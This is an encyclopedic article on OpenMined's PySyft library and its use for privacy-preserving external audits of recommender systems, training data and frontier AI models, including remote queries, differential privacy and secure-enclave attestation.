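# OpenMined: privacy-preserving software and the external auditing of AI systems

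## The confidentiality problem and the first years of PySyft, 2017 to 2020

OpenMined is a nonprofit and open-source community that builds PySyft, a free Python library that lets people answer questions about data or AI models without seeing them. Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, started OpenMined in 2017. His early examples came mostly from medicine, where hospitals refuse to share patient records with one another. PySyft later became a tool for external audits of AI systems, which are carried out by people who do not work for the system's owner.

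Audits of this kind raise a confidentiality problem when a company keeps its model private. If the company gives an outside auditor the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the auditor can run or copy the model, and a thief could steal it from the auditor. If the auditor instead sends test questions to the company's server and reads the answers (black-box access), the company gets a copy of the test. In its August 2026 announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined describes this as a choice about which side takes the risk.

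Both risks are real. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what owners have reason to guard: weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, the model's architecture, its training data, and details of its safeguards that would help someone get around them. Evaluators worry mainly about their questions leaking. If the questions end up in a model's training data, later scores partly measure memory, a problem that Google DeepMind (2026) and others call benchmark contamination. Bucknall and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Evaluators have a further reason to keep tests of hacking ability secret, since the questions may themselves be dangerous.

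Bucknall and colleagues also define a *mutual* privacy problem, which exists when the evaluator needs information that the model owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. They found that existing arrangements for outside testing deal mostly with the first conflict and rarely consider the second.

Some audits need user data as well. To find out what a recommendation system shows people, an auditor needs records of what it showed them. A company that hands over a copy of those records exposes its users and cannot take the copy back. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021), a paper by OpenMined's developers, gives the example of DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. After its creators withdrew it over the use of people's faces without permission, copies stayed online and researchers kept publishing papers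 that used them.

### Founding and early funders

Trask was initially motivated by worries about AI rather than about medical records. In March 2017, blogging as iamtrask (2017), he published a tutorial on encrypted neural networks and offered them as a possible technical answer to the fear that a very powerful AI might harm humanity. Within months there was a business plan based on the idea. IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*, a 2017 article, describes a "gradient marketplace" in which people would train an encrypted model on their own data at home and earn money for improving it, with a blockchain to keep the accounts. Gradients are the corrections that training computes from data. The first PySyft, which Hall and colleagues date to July 2017, fitted that plan. Its introductory page was titled *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, after a kind of encryption that allows arithmetic on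 numbers without decrypting them. PySyft's founding paper, *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* by Ryffel, Trask and colleagues (2018), does not mention the marketplace.

OpenMined had no charity of its own in these years, and other foundations received its grants and passed them on. The OpenMined Foundation, a US tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity with Trask as president, dates only from 2024, according to a tax return reproduced by Siviq, a site with data on nonprofits.

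OpenMined's first grants were small. The RAAIS Foundation, a British charity for AI research and education, paid for three full-time contributors at £2,000 a month for three months, according to OpenMined's *RAAIS Grant Announcement*. In December 2019 the team behind PyTorch, Facebook's machine-learning library, gave $250,000 for fellowships, again through RAAIS. The team wanted part of the work to connect PySyft with CrypTen, a library for encrypted computation on PyTorch. The cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX gave another $300,000 from April 2020, according to Open Collective's *OpenMined* page. The largest early grant came just after this period, when the Sloan Foundation (2021) gave $648,000 for two years of core costs. Sloan put the community at nearly 12,000 members, but far fewer people wrote the code. Ryffel and colleagues thank 117 contributors in 2018, and OpenMined counted a little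 over 400 in 2026.

### Three techniques for ordinary programmers

PySyft brought together three privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people compute on data without revealing it. Specialists already knew all three, but OpenMined wanted to make them usable for programmers who knew PyTorch and no cryptography.

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays in many places. A training round goes like this:

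1. A central server picks some of the participants, say a tenth of the hospitals or phones in the scheme, and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each sends back the changed model, or just the changes, and keeps the data.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to participants with more data, and the average becomes the new model.
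5. The server starts again with a fresh selection, until the model stops improving.

The local passes in step 2 greatly reduce communication. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced this averaging method and tested it on a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. When the digits were well mixed across participants, the network reached 97% accuracy in 34 rounds, about 43 times fewer than when each participant took a single training step per round. When each participant held only two of the ten digits, the same settings took 497 rounds. Hospitals with different patients are closer to this second case.

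Federated learning leaves the data with the participants, but the server still receives each participant's update, which contains information about the data used to compute it. Secure multi-party computation can hide these updates by letting several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs. PySyft's version relied on secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives each party one piece. For example, the secret numbers 12 and 30 could each be split between two parties, with all arithmetic done modulo 97, so that only the remainder after division by 97 counts.

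| | Party A holds | Party B holds | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 12 | 40 | 69 | 12 |
| Shares of 30 | 85 | 42 | 30 |
| Each party's local sum | 28 | 14 | 42 |

Party A adds 40 and 85, gets 125, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 28. Party B does the same with 69 and 42 and gets 14. They combine their results only after this step, and 28 plus 14 is 42, the right answer. Party A learned nothing about the 12 from holding 40, because some second share could combine with 40 to produce any number from 0 to 96.

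Multiplication is harder, since the product of two sums contains cross terms that neither party can compute alone. The usual solution is to have a helper pick random numbers a and b before the calculation, compute c = ab, and give each party a share of all three. To multiply secrets x and y, the parties reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then work out shares of xy from the identity xy = c + db + ea + de. *A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (2020) describes PySyft's helper as a trusted third party. If the helper colluded with one of the parties, x and y would no longer be secret.

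Differential privacy deals with what the *answer* reveals. It adds measured random noise to results, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets how much one person's record may influence what comes out. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5 the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so no answer becomes more than 1.65 times as likely because a particular person is in the data.

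Counting is the simplest case. One person can change a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from the Laplace distribution (peaked at zero, with the same exponential tail on each side) at a scale of 1/ε. For ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and 95% of the answers fall within 6 of the truth. That much noise hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it can be larger than a count of 4. Someone who could ask the same question many times could average out the noise. The Sloan Foundation, an early funder of the method, says that every answered query leaks some privacy. The epsilons of successive answers add up, so a data owner sets a total, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when it runs out.

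### The 2018 design and what it cost

Ryffel and colleagues built this into PyTorch's basic object, the tensor, which is an array of numbers. PySyft attached a chain of further objects to each tensor, and every command passed down the chain. When a programmer called `send()` on a tensor, the data moved to another machine (a "worker"), leaving behind an empty tensor with a pointer that recorded which worker held the data and where. The programmer could then use ordinary PyTorch commands on the pointer, which the remote worker carried out, and call `get()` to bring the result back. Other links in the chain split a tensor into secret shares or converted its decimals into the integers that the sharing protocol requires. For testing, "virtual workers" on one computer simulated a network.

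This convenience made training much slower. Training a small network for ten passes on the Boston Housing dataset, a standard exercise in predicting house prices, took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft with virtual workers, 46 times as long. Both runs were unencrypted, so the slowdown came from the chains and pointers alone. The paper has no timing for encrypted training.

Differential privacy increased the time per batch by about 50% and reduced accuracy. On a set of 768 patient records, a model that predicted diabetes was 70.3% accurate without differential privacy, 67.1% at ε = 4 and 60.6% at ε = 0.5. About 65% of the people in that dataset do not have diabetes, so at the strictest setting the model did no better than always predicting "no". This is not surprising, because with so few records the noise that differential privacy adds is large relative to the signal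 in the data.

The more important gap for auditing, which Ryffel and colleagues admitted, was that the software did not check whether the parties behaved honestly. A participant could therefore corrupt the data or the model without detection. *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), which presented the competing Sherpa.ai framework, called PySyft a low-level tool for advanced users and found no differential privacy mechanism in it. This seems to conflict with the 2018 paper, but Hall and colleagues' own comparison a year later lists differential privacy in PySyft as a third-party feature, so the original code had probably been dropped.

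### Why encryption was slow, and what replaced it

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing handle addition and multiplication well and most other operations badly. A neural network also needs operations such as taking the larger of two numbers, which PySyft's developers had to replace with approximations. Both methods are also slow, for different reasons. Homomorphic encryption turns each small number into a very large one and computes on that. Secret sharing keeps the numbers manageable, but the parties must exchange messages for multiplications, and a network does an enormous number of multiplications. Trask told IBTimes UK in 2017 that he therefore expected to use homomorphic encryption for small models and multi-party computation for big ones.

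Hall and colleagues tested a case in which one party held an image of a handwritten digit, the other held a small neural network, and neither wanted to show the other what it held. The image's owner ran the first layers unencrypted, then encrypted the result, which grew from 2.4 to 270 kilobytes. The network's owner ran the remaining layers on the encrypted data. Processing a single digit this way took 4.17 seconds on a laptop processor. When the network's owner shared one more layer, so that less of the work needed encryption, the time fell to 97 milliseconds. But this gave the image's owner more of the model, and the developers warn that sharing too many layers exposes the model to theft. A company guarding a commercial model would be unlikely to accept that risk.

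OpenMined instead came to rely mostly on a procedure, rather than mathematics, to protect the data. In the 2021 version, the data stayed in a store on the owner's machine, and the owner approved or refused each request for a result, by hand or through a preset policy. In later versions, which run as servers, the researcher writes code against mock data (invented records in the same format as the real ones) and submits it. The owner reads the code, the server runs it on the real data, and only the answer leaves the server. OpenMined used such remote queries in its work with social media companies from 2022.

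The computation now runs at normal speed because the data are not encrypted while it runs, but somebody has to read the code. OpenMined's guide *Review Code Request* tells the owner to check each submission against the owner's rules on releasing data and for malicious commands. Meeting notes from a project to connect PySyft with Google's federated learning software set out a plan to automate some of this review with privacy budgets and programs that scan the code (TensorFlow, 2022). An owner who reads the code also sees the auditor's test, so the redesign protects the owner's secrets but does not, by itself, protect the auditor's.

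### Structured transparency

By 2020 OpenMined had a collection of techniques but no general account of when to use each one. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues provided one in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), written with researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a prior decision about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the count without learning how anyone else voted.

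Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. The first is that anyone who receives a copy of information can do anything with it. The second is that information comes in bundles, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman an address along with the date of birth he needs. The common remedy for both is a trusted inspector who sees everything, but this creates the third problem, which is that someone has to oversee the inspector. An auditor with full access to a company's user records is such an inspector.

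They break the solution into five components. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) later applied the same five to AI governance. The audit examples below are illustrative.

| Component | What it guarantees | Example in an AI audit | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | A test runs on a model while the evaluator never sees the weights and the owner never sees the questions | Multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, secure enclaves |
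| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | A published figure on how often a feed showed violent videos reveals nothing about any one user | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The inputs are what their supplier claims | The evaluator can confirm that the model under test is the version the public uses | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The agreed computation produced the result | The evaluator can confirm that the score came from the full test and not from a selection of easy questions | Cryptographic proofs combined with input privacy tools |
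| Flow governance | No party can change the arrangement alone | The questions cannot go to a second model unless both sides agree | Multi-party computation, shared keys |

The worked addition above shows why one technique is not enough. The parties computed 12 + 30 = 42 without revealing either number, which is perfect input privacy. But if the person who supplied the 12 also learns the total, they can subtract to find the 30. Differential privacy would obscure the total by adding noise, but in its usual form someone has to hold the raw data to do this, and the noise doesn't show that the data were genuine. A digital signature shows where data came from but doesn't hide them. Privacy and verification also conflict, because checking something ordinarily means looking at it.

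Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the framework addresses only means, not ends, so a company could use the same tools to manipulate its users while keeping their data perfectly private. Their larger claim is that with these tools "small actors can audit information to which they do not themselves have access".

That was still some way off in 2021. Hall and colleagues checked their digit-reading demonstration against all five components and needed a different tool for nearly every one: digital credentials to establish who the parties were and which model was in use, partial encryption for input privacy, and differentially private training so that repeated answers would not expose the training data. They had no technical tool for output verification, so the person receiving the prediction had to rely on the authority that had issued the model owner's credentials, which the developers conceded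 "isn't fine-grained trust". This gap is especially serious in an audit, because the model's owner has an interest in a good score.

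## Auditing platforms through remote queries, 2022 to 2024

In January 2022 OpenMined announced that it would work with Twitter on ways for outsiders to study Twitter's algorithms. Its partner was Twitter's machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, known as META (unrelated to the company Meta). Twitter had recently published a study of how its feed amplified political content. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* presents this study as an example of research that outsiders might one day do without receiving the data. OpenMined called this idea a thesis and wanted to test it through pilots in realistic settings before anyone relied on it.

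### The Christchurch Call and the argument over access

The governments that joined later were worried more specifically about extremist content online. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A government inquiry found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies' promises included reviewing whether their algorithms drive users towards such content.

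It was much harder to agree on how outsiders would check. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) describe a year of talks on this, which they took part in as experts for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. They were concerned about a feedback loop. A recommender system learns from what people click, but people can only click what it has shown them, so small biases towards extreme material could grow over time. Knott and colleagues proposed a study that only the platforms could run. Platforms routinely show different versions of a recommender to different groups of users, and the study would use these experiments to see whether the groups later differed in their interest in extremist material.

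Some of the objections concerned privacy. Researchers working inside a company would see personal data, and users who had accepted experiments under the terms of service had not clearly agreed to this one. Other objections were practical. Platforms remove extremist content quickly, which leaves little to measure, and their testing software is designed to improve products. The working group where much of this discussion took place included no company engineers, so members heard technical concerns second-hand.

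Twitter informally offered to run the proposed study but wanted to connect it to its work with OpenMined, and the discussion lapsed. Knott and colleagues were willing to use privacy-enhancing technologies but not to wait for them. They pointed out that Twitter's own amplification study had used their proposed method without needing such technology.

### Who paid, and what happened at Twitter

In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022), a repost of the launch statement for the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand, gives a budget of about US$1.5 million for roughly nine months. OpenMined would build the initiative's software and test it on synthetic data, and trusted partners would then try it on real data. Twitter would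 go first by letting those partners replicate its amplification study.

New Zealand's share was NZ$917,000 from a prime ministerial discretionary fund, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022). The Cabinet paper describes the project as jointly funded with the other three partners. OpenMined later reported that Microsoft had pledged $500,000. The launch statement gives no sum for the US government or Twitter, and lists the proof of concept as Twitter's contribution. Rawhiti-Connell noted in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that Meta, Google and TikTok had not joined.

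Elon Musk took over Twitter about five weeks after the launch. One of the first people he fired was Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had welcomed the Initiative on Twitter's behalf. In The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* (2022), Ardern conceded that Twitter's part in the project was now in "unknown territory". A year later, Trask's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) still listed X/Twitter among the companies OpenMined had worked with to deploy its software. But the results OpenMined has reported come from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video platform Dailymotion. None of them replicates the amplification study, so the test meant to prove the concept seems never to have produced a public result.

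### How a remote query works

The other two platforms used the procedure that OpenMined had adopted in place of heavy encryption. In full, it goes like this:

1. The platform's staff install a PySyft server on the company's own cloud account and load a dataset, such as a log of the videos that the recommender showed.
2. They publish mock data with the same structure.
3. The researcher, who can be anywhere, writes an analysis in an ordinary Python notebook and tests it on the mock data until it runs.
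4. The researcher submits the code, with an explanation of the question it should answer.
5. Someone at the company reads both, and approves the request, refuses it or asks for changes.
6. After approval, the server runs the code on the real log. If the company requires differential privacy, the calculation adds noise to the result.
7. The researcher receives the result, for example a table of averages, and never sees the rows behind it.

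*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in a UK government collection of AI assurance techniques, compares remote queries with the usual alternatives. An auditor who takes a copy of a model needs the computers to run it, and the copy may come to differ from the version the public uses. Visiting the company's offices limits who can do an audit and when. A fixed interface designed by the company permits only the questions the company anticipated. With remote queries, the researcher can write any analysis that Python allows, and the company's staff can review it when they have time.

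Researchers who never hold the data also have fewer agreements to sign. Beers and Toner (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the Dailymotion project avoided the extensive legal review that access to user data normally requires.

OpenMined warns in its entry that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

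### The LinkedIn audit

Four researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, analysed more than 80 million records across the two platforms. The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the technical report, which the Christchurch Call published in 2024. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) later described both audits as part of a proposal for markets in private data. Chen, Bandy, Buckley and Bhatia also co-wrote that paper, which lists OpenMined as their affiliation. Most of the evidence on how well the method worked therefore comes from people connected with its developer.

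LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, which develops open-source software for differential privacy, each row was the post at the top of one user's feed in one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's library, and its data managers set a privacy budget for each query. Neither OpenDP nor Wagh and colleagues say how large the budgets were, so readers cannot tell how strong the protection was or how much noise it added.

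The researchers asked how activity on LinkedIn varied by industry and whether the choice of algorithm changed who saw job advertisements. The published industry result compares each of 18 industries' share of LinkedIn posts with its share of US employment. Technology, finance and law were over-represented by a factor of two to three, and service and government work was under-represented.

Wagh and colleagues present this comparison as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but it does not support that claim. Lawyers and programmers are more likely than cleaners to use LinkedIn, so an unbiased feed would show the same pattern. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have needed to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen.

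LinkedIn's mock data was small, with values in a bell curve and few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data often failed to give a sensible analysis of the real data, and the researchers had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests. Under differential privacy, each exploratory request uses up privacy budget that could have gone to the actual question. Wagh and colleagues still think the LinkedIn study would have been impossible without the mock data.

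### The Dailymotion audit

Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations. Each record listed a video, the algorithm that had recommended it, and the video's "suggestiveness score", Dailymotion's own measure combining signals of violence and sexual content. The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithms promoted highly suggestive videos more than others.

The accounts differ on how the data was protected. In its entry in the UK collection, OpenMined says that differential privacy, with an automatically enforced budget, covered the queries at both platforms. According to Wagh and colleagues, Dailymotion did not require differential privacy and instead had its data governance team read and approve every query by hand. Their later account is more specific about each platform and probably more reliable. They do report that the researchers used differential privacy for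 one calculation, described below.

Beers and Toner summarise the main finding as reassuring, since Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. Wagh and colleagues report that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. The other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5, which suggests that Dailymotion had deliberately kept these algorithms away from riskier material. These results are compatible, but both depend on the company's score, so the audit would have missed any kinds of violent video that the score missed.

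The researchers also measured how unequally each platform spread its recommendations. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when a single item gets them all.

| Platform and algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
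| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* uses the contrast between LinkedIn and Dailymotion as its main example. The contrast deserves some caution because LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session. OpenMined also describes the LinkedIn result as evenness across users but the Dailymotion result as concentration among videos, which are different measurements. The gap between LinkedIn's two rankers is also small enough that the error ranges overlap.

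The Dailymotion figures are also odd. If a tenth of the videos get 75% of the recommendations, the Gini coefficient must be at least 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. It equals 0.65 only if recommendations are spread evenly within the top tenth and evenly among the remaining videos. A coefficient of 0.68 therefore implies very little inequality within either group, which would be strange on a video site, where a few hits usually far outdo other popular videos. The added noise might explain this, or the researchers may have calculated the two figures on different subsets of the data. An outsider would need Dailymotion to approve another query to find out.

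Neither audit looked for terrorist or extremist material, the subject of the Christchurch Call, though the violence signals in Dailymotion's score came close. Logs of what a recommender displayed also could not show how it affected viewers. Knott and colleagues had argued that measuring those effects requires experiments that vary the recommender itself. The launch statement had also promised studies across several platforms at once, using secure multi-party computation, but the researchers queried each company separately through a single coordinating server. Chen and colleagues' suggestions for future work include tracking how content spreads from one platform to another.

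### A hidden training dataset

A later project applied remote queries to language model training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, hosted a non-public training dataset of more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator used PySyft to check whether it contained information about particular biological agents. Most of the dataset was ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a portion with a high concentration of material on the agents. The evaluator searched for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), all relatively harmless stand-ins for the pathogens that a real audit would look for.

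The evaluator ranked documents with TF-IDF, a standard search formula. A document scores highly if the search term occurs in it often and few other documents contain the term. In the usual version, the score is the number of times the term occurs in the document multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. EleutherAI then compared the results with the documents it already knew to be relevant.

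| Search term | Recall (share of relevant documents found) | Precision (share of returned documents that were relevant) | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

The search did well on "subtilis", a word with few variants. For RSV, about nine in ten of the returned documents were irrelevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. That is good enough to establish that a dataset contains something about a virus, which was the project's only goal, but finding no matches would be much weaker evidence that a dataset contains no relevant documents. EleutherAI thinks recall matters most, since a large model can learn from only a few relevant documents.

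EleutherAI could calculate these scores because it had an answer key, which the evaluator of a company's secret dataset would not have. It therefore advises evaluators to measure the accuracy of their methods elsewhere before submitting them. The host inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents and released only a summary, so the evaluator could not read the false alarms and improve the search. The host could also read the search terms. Bucknall and colleagues criticise this kind of neglect of evaluators' privacy.

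OpenMined has taken the same approach outside audits. Reddit began a trial programme with OpenMined in 2024 to give researchers bulk access to Reddit data. The national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy have used PySyft to work on joint analyses without exchanging their records. OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* explains that exchanging such records normally requires lengthy checks before any analysis can start. The social media work has grown more slowly. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still describes a global research network as something that participants "would like" to build.

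### The owner's veto

Trask told the Senate forum that with this technology, a company no longer has to decide whether it trusts a researcher with its data, only whether a particular question should be answered. He compared the method to a sniffer dog, which can detect drugs without anyone emptying the bag.

In these audits, LinkedIn and Dailymotion chose which logs to load and could turn down any question. A platform that knew its algorithm promoted extremist videos could refuse the one query that would reveal it and approve ten others. The published results would then be accurate but misleading. Both platforms had also volunteered, and one belonged to a company that was funding the project, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do.

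Beers and Toner acknowledge the veto and call for legislation in response. They argue that the Christchurch Call project and a later trial involving the AI company Anthropic have removed privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access, and that the remaining obstacle is mostly companies' unwillingness, which legislation can address. They want legal protection for auditors, whom companies can otherwise sue or ban from their services, and legal backing for important research that a company would rather decline. They cite the example of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

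The argument is convincing for user privacy but less so for trade secrets. Researchers got statistics from millions of records without seeing anyone's data, so a company that refuses every such request now needs a reason other than its users' confidentiality. Differential privacy limits what an answer reveals about a person, but a precise answer about how an algorithm ranks videos may reveal a good deal about the algorithm, however many users the data covers. The main protection against this in a remote query is the company's own review of the question, which also lets it refuse embarrassing questions. A law that overrode this veto would have to assign someone else to decide which questions expose real trade secrets.

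Even under compulsion, the researcher would depend on the company for the data. In his statement, Trask says that cryptography can verify answers of this kind, but Wagh and colleagues describe no such check at LinkedIn or Dailymotion, and the procedure would not have revealed whether inconvenient rows had been removed from a log. EleutherAI lists as an open problem how an evaluator can be confident that the code ran as specified and on the promised data. According to Beers and Toner, the remedies are still to come, including ways to stop an owner from deleting records or substituting a different model for the audit. OpenMined was also working on a way for researchers to keep their code private from the owner.

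## The first secure-enclave test on an AI model, 2022 to 2025

In April 2022, while OpenMined was still preparing its social media audits, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $28,320 grant to OpenMined for research on how privacy-enhancing technologies could fit into the technical infrastructure for AI safety. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $6,000,000 for software that would let outside researchers and auditors examine advanced AI systems without compromising privacy, security or intellectual property. *OpenMined — Software for AI Audits* (2023), a page from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, dates this award to September 2023.

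The largest grant, $10,943,400 over two years, followed in June 2025. Good Ventures says the grant is for work on PySyft and secure enclaves for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The three grants total just under $17 million, about 26 times what the Sloan Foundation gave in 2021.

### From user data to frontier models

Trask explained the new direction in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Emma Bluemke and two other researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He was an affiliate of GovAI and, according to its page *Andrew Trask*, also a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

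Bluemke and colleagues argue that it is better to think about AI oversight in terms of which information should flow to whom than in terms of "privacy" and "access". They take this idea from the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that people care more about whether information flows appropriately than about restricting it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to an employer.

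For AI, this means a company has more options than publishing a model or keeping it closed. Publishing lets every researcher study the model, but the company can't take the weights back or check how people use them. Bluemke and colleagues propose that researchers first specify what a study needs, which might be the model itself, material for assessing its risks (such as the company's own test results), or the training code needed to reproduce it. The parties can then build an information flow that carries only what the study needs.

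Bluemke and colleagues add an "edit problem" to the difficulties Trask described in 2020. Whoever stores information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. For example, a company could pass an audit with one model and then sell another. They suggest a public registry of audited models, so that users could check cryptographically that their answers come from a model on the list.

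They conclude more broadly that auditing, checking deployed models and sharing control of a model all need much the same software. They want it built on open standards, as the internet was, before companies settle on separate proprietary systems. OpenMined makes open-source software of this kind, so Trask had an interest in that conclusion, but the risk of incompatible systems is real.

The uses they describe are mostly sketches, and the only existing project they cite is the Christchurch Call's. Their discussion of outside scrutiny focuses on protecting the model owner's secrets. They write that access through an online interface solves the problem of copying. It does keep evaluators from copying the weights, but the model owner can still copy the evaluator's questions.

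Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce announced a partnership with OpenMined on 30 October 2023, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). The government had created the Taskforce to evaluate the dangers of frontier models, and OpenMined was to help develop and deploy infrastructure for safety research "across governments and AI research organisations". The Taskforce had also just recruited Rumman Chowdhury to work on safety infrastructure. Chowdhury had led META, the Twitter team with which OpenMined began its work on platforms. The new UK AI Safety Institute then took over the Taskforce's work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined in 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

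Remote queries did not suit this work, because the company reads the researchers' code. This mattered little to the researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, whose questions were not secret. But an institute testing whether a model gives dangerous help with biology must keep its questions secret from the company, while the company still needs to keep the model's weights secret from the institute.

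OpenMined's June 2023 plan, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, considers audits that combine an AI company's records with data from other organisations, for example to find out whether film recommendations at bedtime disrupt people's sleep. The usual intermediary for this is an organisation that everyone trusts with their data, but OpenMined proposed a secure enclave instead. An organisation fit to look after both a hospital's data and a bank's would need to know both industries, and would then probably have business interests in them.

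### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how enclaves guard cloud customers against a provider that looks at their data, or that runs a different program from the one they requested and sends back false results.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, with which it signs statements, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys so that outsiders can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

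The chip protects the data with a separate key, creating a new one each time an enclave starts and destroying it when the enclave stops. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the chip encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. Because the computation itself runs on unencrypted data, enclaves are far faster than the encrypted computation that OpenMined had tried earlier. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%.

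Encrypted memory is not enough, though, because the program inside the enclave can read everything and might send it elsewhere. The users need to know what that program is before they send any data. They find out through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software the enclave is running:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. To measure a layer is to compute its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
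2. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. The report also includes a random number that the user has just supplied, which prevents the operator from presenting an old report, and a new public key from inside the enclave, which ties the user's encrypted connection to that enclave.
3. The user compares the hashes with the expected ones. The expected values come from reproducible builds: the developers publish the source code in such a way that anyone who builds it gets an identical file, bit for bit, and so the same hash.
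4. If the signature, the random number and every hash are correct, the user sends the data.

If the operator secretly changes the program to copy test questions to an outside disk, the program's hash changes, the evaluator's check fails, and the questions never leave the evaluator's computer. The operator can't edit the report either, since only the chip can sign it.

Reproducible builds matter because a hash by itself shows only that the enclave is running *some* fixed program. Users can rely on others to rebuild the software, since one honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

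Developers remove remote login from the software because an administrator could otherwise use it to change the program after the chip had signed the report. They also restrict outgoing messages. A few of the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed-source, so users must trust the manufacturer for those.

### Two millionaires and one enclave

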